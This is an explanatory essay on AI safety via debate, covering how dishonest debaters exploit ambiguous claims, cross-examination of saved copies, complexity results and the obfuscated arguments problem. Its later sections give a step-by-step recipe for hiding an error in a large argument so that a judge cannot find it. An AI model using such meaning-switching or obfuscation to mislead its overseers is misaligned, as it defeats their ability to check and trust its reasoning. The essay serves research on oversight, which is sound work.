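Recursion made dishonest debaters defend one claim at a time, but it also gave them a new way to evade challenges. A claim taken out of its surrounding argument often has more than one reasonable meaning, and the debater who wrote it can choose whichever suits the current dispute. Barnes and colleagues soon encountered this problem in their physics debates, where even a phrase that looked straightforward could be ambiguous, and the outcome could depend on which meaning a debater claimed to have intended.

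### One claim, two meanings

In its general form, the tactic is a two-step argument for a false conclusion Y:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

The claim X has two reasonable readings. In the first, X is true but does not imply Y, and in the second, X would imply Y but is false. The argument therefore fails once X is given a single meaning. But the next round of the debate covers only one step of the argument. The dishonest debater claims to have meant the first reading if the honest debater challenges whether X is true, and the second if the honest debater challenges whether X implies Y.

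Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, says they only meant a much weaker one. In ordinary conversation, a listener may notice when the speaker later returns to the bold claim, but in these debates the debater never has to return to it, because whoever wins the disputed round wins the whole debate.

Judges couldn't rule against debaters just for being ambiguous. Honest debaters were ambiguous too, because nobody can explain an unfamiliar physical concept exactly in a couple of sentences.

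### What counts as "the iceberg"

The tactic came up in debates about the iceberg with an air bubble. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sits lower in the water and its displacement increases (claim X), which makes the bath overflow (claim Y).

In the earlier example, 90 grams of ice contain a bubble of 20 cubic centimetres. If the whole bubble is below the waterline, the iceberg displaces 90 cubic centimetres of water, 70 with ice and 20 with air. When the air escapes, the ice sinks until 90 cubic centimetres of it are under water.

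If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement has increased from 70 to 90 cubic centimetres, but the extra ice under water only replaces the air that has left, so the water level doesn't change. If "the iceberg" means the ice together with its air, an increase in its displacement would raise the water level, but the total is 90 cubic centimetres both before and after.

Barnes and colleagues list several more ambiguities in the same phrase. The displacement "due to" the ice might mean the volume of ice below the waterline, which is 70 cubic centimetres at the start, or the volume of water that the ice's weight pushes aside, which is 90. "Weight" might mean mass times gravity or the actual downward force, which differ slightly because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little. The iceberg also displaces air. Volume and displacement are fairly easy ideas for a judge, so the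 group expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar ones.

### Why the honest debater couldn't expose the switch

An honest debater could ask which meaning the opponent intended before choosing what to challenge. But this used up space in the debate, and the answer might contain more ambiguous words.

They could also wait for the switch and then tell the judge that the opponent had first used the claim to show that the total amount of displaced water increases, and was now defending only an increase for the ice. The wording Barnes and colleagues suggest for this objection takes up about 220 of the 250 characters allowed, which left almost no room to explain the physics. The judge also had to compare the current round with an earlier one. The group found that this didn't seem to work reliably.

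The rules let debaters number a piece of text and refer back to it with, for example, "(3)". This saved characters but didn't make an ambiguous phrase any clearer.

When X has only two readings, one clear answer is enough to establish which is meant. The tactic is much harder to stop when no description short enough for the judge to read can limit X to one reading. At least two readings then remain after every clarification, so the dishonest debater can still switch between them.

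### Questioning a saved copy

The group's solution was cross-examination, an idea that Barnes and colleagues say a conversation with Chelsea Voss inspired. A debater can question a copy of the opponent, saved at the moment when the opponent made a particular statement. It works as follows:

1. The questioner picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question about it, using at most 200 characters.
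2. A copy of the debater who wrote that text, exactly as they were just after writing it, answers in at most 200 characters. The copy doesn't know how the debate went on.
3. The questioner can ask again a moderate number of times, for example ten. The copies can't communicate with one another.
4. The questioner chooses one question and answer to show the judge in place of an argument.

All this happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on the exchanges that the questioner leaves out.

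A copy can't pick the convenient meaning, because it doesn't know which step of the argument the honest debater will challenge. If the copies all give the same meaning, the honest debater challenges the step that fails under it. If they give different meanings, the honest debater can show the judge an answer that contradicts what the opponent is now saying. If the copies give one meaning 60% of the time and the other 40%, asking ten times will produce both answers in more than 99% of cases.

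Repeated questioning is also risky for honest debaters. If an honest debater answers carelessly 5% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers will be careless, and the opponent can show the judge a careless answer and omit the rest.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. The question fits easily into 200 characters, and the copies might respond in three ways.

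- **Only the ice.** The honest debater accepts that the ice's displacement increases and challenges the step from there to the overflow. The bath overflows only if the total displacement increases, and the opponent's claim doesn't establish that.
- **The ice and the air.** The honest debater challenges the claim that the iceberg sinks lower. The air doesn't sink, because it escapes.
- **Neither, or no answer.** The honest debater rewords the question to deal with any reasonable complaint. If the copies keep avoiding it, the honest debater shows the judge an exchange as evidence that the opponent is being evasive.

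The group was least sure about the third case and thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination. They were hopeful because a debater has to say something specific to make an argument. If a copy won't say whether it accepts a claim, the honest debater can quote that answer when the opponent later relies on the claim.

Cross-examination also helped with problems other than ambiguity. A debater could use it to make an opponent take a position on a question they had been ignoring. Debaters could also establish in advance which claims they both accepted.

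### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues describe the same problem in a long computation. Suppose a dishonest debater makes a false claim about the contents of a computer's memory after 2^20 (about a million) steps. The debater describes the memory at the start, halfway through and at the end. If these descriptions are complete, the honest debater can find the mistake by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting debate. The dishonest debater describes a new midpoint each time, and after 20 rounds the dispute is about a single step.

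Suppose the memory holds a million bits. A description of 250 characters can specify only about 2,000 of them. After a couple of rounds, the start, midpoint and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. A huge number of possible midpoints fit some version of the start, and a huge number fit some version of the end, even if none fits both. As with the iceberg, whichever half the honest debater challenges, the opponent can find a reading that makes that half correct.

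Cross-examination makes halving work again. The honest debater knows what a copy of the opponent from the start of the debate would say about any bit of the memory at any step. If the copies would sometimes disagree, the honest debater uses their more common answer. Together these answers form a complete, unwritten record of the computation. The record ends in the wrong state, so it contains at least one wrong step, and the honest debater steers the debate there.

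A single step involves so few bits that the judge can read them all. If the dishonest debater gives the values in the record, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If the dishonest debater changes a value to make the step look right, the honest debater asks copies about that bit until one gives the original value, then shows the judge the contradiction. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses a recursive form of cross-examination to study how little a judge needs to check. One debater works through the judge's calculation, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that part of the calculation.

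The group concluded that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and can be checked in exponential time. One example is a giant sudoku with far more squares than anyone could read and clues generated by a short rule. One debater claims that the puzzle can be solved and has a full solution in mind. If that solution repeats a number in a row, the other debater asks one copy of the first debater about one square and another copy about the second, and the judge compares the answers. A debater asked about both squares could change one of the numbers to hide the repeat, but each copy hears about only one square.

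In the sudoku, the honest debater has to find one clash among exponentially many squares. As with the PSPACE result, the proof assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the proof leaves open whether real models could carry out the strategy, and whether the dishonest side would gain an advantage if they couldn't.

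The argument also assumes that each debater knows how the other would answer any question. Barnes and colleagues justified this by saying that the two are copies of each other. One reader of their write-up objected that two copies racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and wouldn't know what the other had worked out. Someone suggested in reply that one model could produce both sides of the debate, so that the two sides share its internal calculations as well as its training. This person admitted being fairly uncertain about the idea, but less uncertain than about whether anything like debate would work at all.

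Evan Hubinger's July 2020 survey of such proofs, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, explains that a result like this means the judge could trust an answer they couldn't check, if they knew the model was playing optimally. One reader argued that no physical machine could play optimally on problems this hard, so the proofs don't show that any machine we actually train will be safe. Another thought it was still worth knowing what optimal play would lead to, because people reasonably put more trust in learning algorithms that have similar idealised guarantees.

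### Standing in for a copy of a person

It is easy to save a copy of a language model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true. The OpenAI group had to find a substitute because its debaters were people.

One option was to replay part of the debate. If a debater gives a cross-examination answer that the opponent didn't expect, the debate goes back to the round the question was about. The debater confirms what they meant, and the opponent can now make different choices. If a debate reaches the end without going back, both sides could predict every answer they wanted to use, which has the same effect as making them commit to those answers in advance. A losing debater could keep going back forever, so this version relies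 on good faith. Barnes and Christiano add that debaters should tell each other beforehand as much as possible about how they intend to answer.

The other option used teams of two. Suppose Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. Alice and Bob can write notes about what they mean, which they can both read but the judge can't. If Alice suspects Bob has changed his meaning to suit the later debate, she can challenge his answer. Bob's partner then comes in, reads the debate and notes only up to the original statement, and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. The group had not tested this version when it published the idea in February 2020.

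Readers quickly found problems with it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should challenge even if a wrong guess would mean losing the debate. A challenge also lets Alice's partner read everything that has happened, so Alice could use one just to pass on information. And the rules didn't cover cases where the two answers were identical or differed only in style.

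One reader suggested asking Bob and his partner a yes-or-no question and giving Alice the win if they disagreed. The reader admitted that Alice could then ask something so obscure that two honest people might well disagree. Another reader worried that Bob's partner could predict how the debate would go and give the answer Bob would later want.

In the simpler December version, a teammate who has read the debate only up to the original statement answers the cross-examination questions directly. Nobody has to guess who wrote what, so a losing team can no longer take a 50% gamble. Debaters also have a reason to leave clear notes, but an honest team can still contradict itself if one member misunderstands the other's notes.

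The evidence that cross-examination helped is mostly the group's own impression. Barnes and colleagues call it promising in several practical examples but don't report how often it changed a verdict. Barnes told Filan that saved copies had made the debate mechanism feel "a lot more promising", and the group kept them in the December rules. A newer form of debate, prover-estimator debate, leaves out counterarguments. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists how to add counterarguments and cross-examination to it as an open problem.

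### A game that may have no stable solution

Barnes and colleagues also worried about how cross-examination would affect models in training, because it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while giving the same answers as its own copies. But the opponent is a copy of the same model, so anything that helps a debater's copies coordinate also helps the opponent predict their answers.

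A game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two illustrates this. All four players are copies of one another, teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they have no secret way to coordinate. If a team always plays rock, the other team can always play paper. Players usually avoid this by choosing at random, but two teammates who each choose at random will match only a third of the time. The other team can therefore exploit any strategy a team uses.

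The group thought that debate with cross-examination had no equilibrium either, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. Training would then have no optimal play to settle on, and the models might behave strangely or keep changing strategies.

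## When did arguments whose flaw nobody could find first appear?

In the second half of 2019, Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes when the group came across a dishonest argument that led to a false conclusion, though neither side could say which step was wrong. Cross-examination works by getting a debater to reveal what they mean, but here the dishonest debater didn't know the flaw and so couldn't reveal it. The researchers had known since 2018 that something like this could happen in theory.

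### Warnings before the experiments

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues pointed out that debating a question might take more ability than knowing its answer. They treated this mainly as a competitive problem, because developers would be less likely to use debate if it produced weaker systems than other training methods. They also wrote that no practical system could play optimally, so what matters is how nearly optimal debaters behave. They hoped that such debaters, even if they sometimes missed arguments, wouldn't try to mislead the judge, but called this hope "far from a solid argument".

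Their discussion of simulations that involve chance came closest to the later problem. Debaters can check a long simulation by halving it repeatedly until they disagree about a single step. But suppose each step is a coin toss that moves a marker one place left or right, and a dishonest debater claims that the marker moved right 100 times in a row. Each step is plausible, so an opponent who examines any one of them finds nothing wrong, even though the chance of 100 moves to the right in a row is only about 1 in 10^30.

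In this case, the opponent could point to the marker's unlikely position. Irving and colleagues didn't believe that such a revealing measurement would always exist. Fixing the coin tosses in advance would make the PSPACE theorem apply again, but they thought practical systems probably couldn't learn to play the resulting debate. They left the problem open.

In early 2019, Irving still expected a lack of specifics to hurt liars. In *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, a Future of Life Institute podcast published that March, he described a debate about whether quantum computers can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. If a dishonest debater says they can, the honest debater asks for an algorithm. A liar who replies that there may be one, but doesn't know what it is, will probably lose. This works well when the liar can't produce the details, but a month later,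 in the talk about black swans, Irving gave an example in which the honest debater can't produce them.

### Water from two pipes

The 2019 debate was about whether water would squirt farther from one pipe than from the other. Barnes and colleagues report that Barnes, while playing both debaters, believed the water had to squirt equally far from both pipes if no energy was lost to friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine.

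To see why, suppose both pipes drain the same tank at the same depth, but water leaves one faster. Without friction, the slower pipe would work equally well in reverse. Someone could slow down the fast jet, keep the energy this releases, send the water back through the slower pipe into the tank, and repeat this forever. So any correct argument that one pipe squirts farther has to involve friction or some other loss of energy.

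The dishonest debater's argument involved neither. It used Bernoulli's principle, a standard result about moving fluids, and went roughly like this:

1. Where water flows faster, its pressure is lower, as long as its height stays the same and it loses no energy.
2. The pressure is therefore higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
4. So water squirts farther from the pipe with the higher pressure.

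Barnes had good reason to think this was wrong. The conclusion is false without friction, and the argument couldn't rely on friction because it used Bernoulli's principle, which assumes there is none. But each step sounded like ordinary textbook physics, and the honest debater couldn't point to a flaw.

An arrangement of pipes shows how this reasoning can fail. Suppose a wide pipe and a narrow one run from the same tank to nozzles of equal size, both one metre below the water's surface. Water moves through the wide pipe at 1 metre per second and through the narrow one at 3. By Bernoulli's principle, the pressure in the wide pipe is about 9,300 pascals above the surrounding air pressure, and in the narrow pipe about 5,300. The first two steps of the argument are correct. But the slower water in the wide pipe has to speed up more before it leaves the nozzle, and this uses up exactly the extra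 pressure. Both jets come out at about 4.4 metres per second. Step 3 is true if the water in both pipes starts at the same speed, but here the starting speeds differ.

The mistake is easy to understand once someone points to step 3, but the honest debater has to find it without that help. A better physicist might have found the flaw in Barnes's debate within a minute, so the case alone shows only that one person didn't know enough about fluids. But every real debater has gaps in their knowledge, and a dishonest opponent can look for them.

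The group's earlier fixes didn't help here. The dishonest debater wasn't avoiding questions or switching between meanings, so a saved copy of that debater would have given the same four steps. Since one person was playing both sides, the honest debater already knew everything the dishonest one knew.

### Why the judge shouldn't just weigh the two arguments

The honest debater still had the perpetual motion argument, which is short and would convince many judges. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that it might have won this debate, but they didn't want to depend on that. They wanted the judge to decide the debate on one very small claim. In subjects the judge doesn't understand, this seemed more likely to work than comparing the overall strength of two large arguments.

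To compare whole arguments, a judge needs some sense of what good reasoning in the subject looks like. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, a complicated argument might look fishy to someone who knows that arguments about energy are usually simpler. In a debate about quantum physics, Barnes would have "no idea" what a reasonable argument looks like. A lay judge has the same problem with most questions debate is meant for, and would probably choose whichever argument sounded better.

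### A string that nobody can produce

In February 2020, Barnes and colleagues named the difficulty the long computation problem. Under their rules at the time, the judge accepted an argument if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore make up a very large argument with a small mistake somewhere inside, and the honest debater would lose the point because they couldn't find it.

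They gave two formal examples in which the honest debater struggles for reasons other than being bad at physics. The first is a search problem, where the question is whether any string of ones and zeros passes a certain test. The honest debater has an argument that one must exist but doesn't know which.

This is common in mathematics. For example, if a program gives every computer file a 100-digit code, at least two files must share a code, because there are more possible files than codes. Finding such a pair may still be practically impossible.

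The dishonest debater claims that no string passes the test, because none that starts with 0 passes and none that starts with 1 passes. At least one of those two reasons is false, but the honest debater can only guess which. The honest debater picks one, the dishonest debater splits it into two cases by the second digit, and the honest debater has to guess again. This continues until one string is left. If the strings have 30 digits and only one passes, the honest debater will find it in about one in a billion debates. In the other debates, the last string fails the test, and the judge rules for the dishonest debater.

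Cross-examination doesn't help because the dishonest debater doesn't know the string either. Barnes and colleagues generally described the long computation problem as letting dishonest debaters force a draw, but in this example they expected the dishonest debater to win almost every time.

### An overcount that disappears

Repeated halving worked for counting primes because the honest debater knew the correct count for every part of the range. In the second example, which undermines this method, the debaters can count exactly only in small ranges and have to estimate in larger ones, although they happen to know the exact total for one large range.

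Say this range consists of 64 blocks, each small enough to count, and both debaters know that it contains 640 objects. The dishonest debater claims 648 and has to divide this total between the two halves. They first make an honest estimate of about 320 for each half, and then add 4 to both. Each claim is now slightly too high, but both are close enough to the estimates that neither stands out. The honest debater chooses a half to challenge, the dishonest debater divides it in the same way, and the overcount shrinks:

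| Halvings so far | Blocks left | True count | Claimed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 640 | 648 |
| 1 | 32 | 320 | 324 |
| 2 | 16 | 160 | 162 |
| 3 | 8 | 80 | 81 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 40 or 41 |

For simplicity, the table gives every block exactly 10 objects. In a real case the number would vary from block to block, and the debaters' estimates would be slightly off.

After three halvings the overcount is 1, so from then on one half's count is right and the other's is too high by 1. An honest debater who can't estimate precisely enough to tell which half is wrong has to guess. It takes three more guesses to get down to a single block, so the debate ends at a miscounted block only one time in eight. With 1,024 blocks and the same overcount of 8, it takes seven more guesses, and the chance falls to one in 128.

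If an argument contains k errors, each random choice rules out about half of them, so about one is left after log2(k) choices. Log2(k) is the number of times k can be halved before it reaches 1, so for 8 errors it is 3. Each further choice is as likely as not to rule out that last error. Barnes and colleagues concluded that if a debate has many more levels than log2(k), the honest debater probably won't find any error.

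A bigger lie is easier to catch. If the dishonest debater claimed 704 objects instead of 648, the overcount would average 1 per block, and almost any path would end at an error. The tactic therefore works best when the false answer is only slightly wrong or can be supported by a few mistakes.

It also depends on how good the debaters' estimates are. If the estimates are poor, the dishonest debater will introduce new mistakes while dividing up the total, and the debate may end at one of them. Very good estimates let the honest debater tell which half is too high. Barnes and colleagues assumed that estimates are rough for large ranges and improve as the ranges shrink. Under that assumption, the honest debater loses track of the overcount early, and by the end the dishonest debater's claims are usually correct.

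### From the next problem to a limit

In February 2020, Barnes and colleagues hoped to solve this problem as they had solved the earlier ones. They called it "the next problem we're working on" and listed it alongside other concerns, such as whether debates with cross-examination have a stable solution.

The Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest of AI safety research, covered the work on 12 February in an issue titled "Improving debate and factored cognition through human experiments". Rohin Shah, who wrote the summary, highlighted the long computation problem among the open concerns, but was more optimistic about debate after reading the group's examples. In August, when Barnes was looking for people to play the dishonest side, the group still thought a trained honest debater should win.

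On 23 December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that changing the rules of debate had fixed various problems, but that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They were concerned about long arguments with only a few flawed steps, where both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the flaws. They had no fix, and thought the problem might be an important limitation of both debate and iterated amplification. Two weeks later, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter was titled "Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate".

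The new name also reflected a change in what worried the group. Debaters might run into a long computation on certain questions, whereas a dishonest debater obfuscates an argument on purpose. In February, the group had some formal examples and one debate that Barnes had stumbled into. By December, as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

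They wrote that Irving and others had raised the general problem, that honest play can be too hard for real debaters, several years earlier. They linked to a document about it, but a reader found that the document was private. They said the "only new thing" was that in human debates in ordinary language, a dishonest debater can often create this situation in a way that seems hard to tell apart from honest play.

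Barnes told Filan that the tactic doesn't have to look like cryptography. A debater can make a lot of confusing claims about physics and keep supporting them with more claims, so that there must be a mistake somewhere but nobody can tell where. Barnes added that the group had not robustly shown this by experiment. If the problem came up only with special mathematical questions, such as finding the factors of an enormous number, judges could learn to distrust any debater who brought one up.

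In the same interview, Barnes said the researchers thought that changing the rules had fixed the earlier problems of ambiguity and of getting debates to focus on the right point. But Barnes didn't think any rule change would fix obfuscated arguments, and expected to need a completely different approach.

Irving, who had hired Barnes to run the human experiments, was less definite. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), he described the problem as an obstacle that Barnes and Christiano weren't sure how to overcome, and said that research on debate was still at an early stage. He kept looking for better rules. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, later proposed a form of debate designed to avoid the problem.

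## How is an obfuscated argument built, and why can a judge not tell it from an honest one?

The water pipe argument had only a few steps. Barnes and Christiano define an obfuscated argument as a much larger one, and they also describe the kind of honest argument a judge could mistake it for.

### The definition

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is wrong | The conclusion is right |
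| Effect of errors | A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid | Even a fairly small number of flaws would make the argument invalid |
| Size | So large that no simple way of searching is likely to find a flaw | So large that a random search for such a flaw is hopeless |
| What the opponent says | The honest debater says that any given step has a small chance of being flawed | The dishonest debater says that there are enough flaws to sink the argument, but can't say where |

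Each condition on the dishonest side rules out a way of catching the lie. If many steps were flawed, an honest debater who picked steps at random would soon hit one. If the argument were short, the judge could read all of it. If the honest debater knew where the flaw was, they could steer the debate to it, as in the prime-counting example. And if neither debater knew that the conclusion was wrong, the question would be too hard for them, and debate was never meant to reveal what neither debater knows.

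The obvious way for an honest debater to defend a sound argument is to say that the opponent is competent and has looked for a mistake, so they would have found one if it existed. Most judges would accept this about a ten-line sum. Barnes and Christiano add the further condition that the honest debater can't get the judge to accept this claim. The claim may be untrue, because a competent opponent could easily miss a flaw in such a long argument. The honest debater may not know whether it is true. Or they may know that it is, but only from a feel for the subject gained from many examples, which they can't turn into an argument that a layperson could check.

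The judge then has a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about whether the risk of a flaw is low enough to trust the conclusion. Checking a step hardly helps, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct, as every step is in an honest one.

### A number that nobody could factor

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to find its factors. Mathematicians know that it isn't prime, but nobody had found its factors when Barnes and Christiano wrote their report.

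A person can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If an odd number n is prime, then dividing 2^(n−1) by n always leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 15, 2^14 is 16,384, and dividing that by 15 leaves 4. So 15 isn't prime, and the calculation shows this without using its factors, 3 and 5.

Now suppose two debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test like this one, which shows that it does, and defends the test with a proof in two parts:

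1. A certain lemma is true. (In the example above, this would be the fact about remainders.)
2. If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it identifies a number as not prime.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and also gives an argument in two parts:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

They choose X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two statements are equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably tell could find the smaller factor by halving the range about a thousand times, which would solve the challenge.

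So the honest debater can only reply, "I'm not sure which of your steps is wrong, but one of them must be." The dishonest debater can make the same reply to the proof about the test. If the debaters keep breaking both arguments down, each argument ends at a small statement that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. A judge who checks one statement from each argument will almost certainly find nothing wrong with either.

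Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the arguments are so different in kind. Proofs that such tests work are fairly short, while factoring a 617-digit number is notoriously hard. Barnes told Filan that it would be "kind of obvious" that finding a mistake in the proof is easier than finding the factors. The honest debater can therefore use the defence that the further condition is meant to rule out, arguing that the opponent should have found any mistake in the proof but couldn't be expected to find the factors. A reader of the December report asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof, and with a proof this short, it seems the judge could.

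The defence gets weaker as the honest argument gets longer. Barnes and Christiano point out that people have believed incorrect proofs for years. In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error. If experts can overlook a mistake for that long, a judge can't conclude much when one opponent doesn't find one during a debate.

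### A recipe for hiding an error

The method that Barnes and Christiano give for building an obfuscated argument doesn't depend on mathematics, and the debater who uses it doesn't have to know where the error will end up:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, which may or may not be true.
2. Pick a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
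3. Make sure that the sub-claim is substantial enough to support your answer if you are allowed to assume it, even if it is in fact false.
4. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer. Then treat each of these as a new answer to defend, and repeat.

A company's accounts are an easier example than physics. Suppose both debaters know from the bank balance that a company lost money last year, but neither has seen the figures for each region. The dishonest debater has to argue that the company made a profit, and claims that its European business did. A company that makes money overall probably makes money in Europe, but suppose one that loses money overall is equally likely to make or lose money there. The dishonest debater then claims that the rest of the company didn't lose more than Europe made.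 If both claims were true, the company would have made a profit, so at least one is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which to attack.

If the honest debater challenges the European profit, the dishonest debater divides Europe into France and everywhere else and does the same thing again. If the honest debater instead challenges the claim about the rest of the company, both sides have to argue as if Europe made a profit, because under the December rules, each debater must assume that the opponent's earlier answers were right. If Europe actually made a loss, the dishonest debater has gained a false premise that the honest debater can't dispute in that round.

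After many rounds, the dishonest debater has a claim that is easy to defend. Either the claim happens to be true (for example, that one shop in Lyon made a profit in March), or the debater has collected enough useful false premises to support a false one.

The tactic needs sub-claims on which the honest debater has no useful opinion, so that they have only a 50% chance of picking the side with the error. If they have to guess each time, they will follow the error all the way down through ten rounds in about 0.1% of debates. If they could identify the correct side 90% of the time, they would do so in about 35%. A human liar might struggle to find ten such sub-claims in a row. It should be easier when both debaters are copies of one model, because the dishonest copy can look for claims that it is unsure about itself.

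### The same recipe in formal logic

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where one can calculate exactly how well the error is hidden. Here "A ⇒ F" means "if A, then F", which counts as false only when A is true and F is false.

Suppose F is false and the dishonest debater has to prove it. They choose a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claim:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

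Together these would prove F. Statement (1) is true exactly when A is true, and (2) is true exactly when A is false. So exactly one of them is false, and nobody who is unsure about A can tell which.

The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using two more statements, B and C, that also have an even chance of being true. To defend (1), they claim:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

To defend (2), they claim:

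- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Each pair of claims, if true, would prove the claim above it, so there is no faulty inference to attack. The error must be in one of the four leaves.

Suppose first that A is true. Then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because an "if, then" statement with a true conclusion is always true. But A ⇒ F is false. If C is true, (2.1) is false, because its premise is true and its conclusion is false, and (2.2) is true, because its premise is false. If C is false, (2.1) is true and (2.2) is false.

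Now suppose A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, so (2.1) and (2.2) are both true. If B is true, (1.1) is false and (1.2) is true. If B is false, (1.1) is true and (1.2) is false.

| A | Other statement that matters | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | (2.1) |
| True | C is false | (2.2) |
| False | B is true | (1.1) |
| False | B is false | (1.2) |

If A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one.

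The same trick works at any depth. To defend any claim P, the debater chooses a new statement Q and claims Q ⇒ P and (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P. Both are true if P is true, and exactly one is false if P is false. Each level therefore doubles the number of leaves without adding any false ones.

After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, and one is false. A debate that follows a random path reaches it with probability 1/1,024. If the judge checks 100 different leaves, the chance of finding it is only about 10%. Suppose the judge starts by thinking the argument is equally likely to be obfuscated or entirely sound. After checking 100 leaves and finding nothing wrong, they should be only about 53% confident that it is sound. With twenty levels, a judge who checks 100 leaves would find the error only about once in 10,000 attempts.

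The dishonest debater doesn't have to write out the whole tree, because a debate follows only one path. They need one new statement per round, so ten statements are enough to hide the error among 1,024 leaves.

This proves that someone can spread an error very thinly, but the argument wouldn't fool many people. A, B and C can be about anything, and a judge might well ask what a coin toss has to do with F. Some of the leaves, such as (2.2), also still contain F, so the judge may not be able to check them without already knowing the answer to the original question. To avoid such oddities, the recipe requires sub-claims to be relevant and to sound honest, which takes more skill than the logic does.

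*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gets a similar result without these special formulas. It models what an AI system has learned as a black box that answers some questions in a single step and returns "I don't know" for others. Suppose an argument has 1,000 main steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000 small steps, or a million in all. Recursion normally reduces this to about 2,000 steps, because the debaters write out the 1,000 main steps and then explain only the one they disagree about. But a dishonest debater can choose main steps for which the black box returns "I don't know", and get exactly one of them wrong. Neither side knows which one is wrong, so the opponent has to go through the explanation of every step, which brings the total back to a million.

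### The physics trees

The December report links to obfuscated argument trees for three of the group's physics questions, which are about the icebergs, a train on a circular track, and a ball on a string. Each node of a tree is a question with an honest answer (H) and a dishonest answer (D). Below it are sub-questions whose dishonest answers are supposed to show that the dishonest answer above is the better one. A tree is flawed if the sub-answers fail to support the answer above them, or if one of the dishonest answers is clearly worse than the honest alternative.

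The train question appears to be "Switch", a puzzle from *Thinking Physics*. 15ongm posted what seems to be the same puzzle on a physics forum, in *Conservation of Angular Momentum & Energy question*. A streetcar coasts without friction around a large circular track until a switch sends it onto a smaller circle. Does it speed up, slow down, or keep the same speed?

The streetcar keeps the same speed, because the rails push it at right angles to its motion, which changes its direction but not its speed. The dishonest answer in the group's tree is that it speeds up. This is tempting because a ball whirling on a string does speed up when someone pulls the string in. By the usual formula, the ball's speed multiplied by its radius stays constant. Applied to a streetcar that moves from a circle of 20 metres to one of 10, the formula would double its speed from, say, 5 metres per second to 10. The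 streetcar would then have four times as much kinetic energy, though nothing had supplied the extra energy.

An argument that simply used this formula would be wrong but not obfuscated, because a physicist could identify the mistake immediately. The formula requires a force that always points at one fixed centre, and the rails' push stops pointing at the same centre when the streetcar changes circles. To obfuscate the argument, the dishonest debater has to replace the formula with many smaller questions on which the physicist has no ready opinion.

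Wrong sub-claims about the streetcar can sound credible. 15ongm's teacher had apparently said that the force from the track does work on the train during the switch, meaning that it adds or removes energy. Someone on the forum asked in reply which way that force points compared with the train's velocity. Anyone who knows how the direction of a force affects energy could settle the matter from that question, but 15ongm had heard the opposite from a physics teacher and was still confused.

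Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws in their three trees except by looking at every node. At each early branch, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. A reader noticed that, in the tree about the ball, the honest debater's probabilities matched those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false and doubted every part equally. The honest debater knew enough physics to reject the conclusion, but this knowledge did not help them choose where to look.

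The tactic doesn't depend on the formal rules. Barnes and Christiano link to an example from a debate in which one side explains and the other asks questions, and to two more from ordinary free-text exchanges. They were less sure how much it helped there, since dishonest debaters already had so many other tactics.

### What honest trees look like

Barnes and Christiano built parts of two honest trees to see whether honest arguments were short and solid, in which case judges could simply distrust long and fragile ones. The honest tree for "Switch" already had about 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. At its leaves, the debaters' biggest disagreement was whether a claim was almost 100% certain or only 96% certain.

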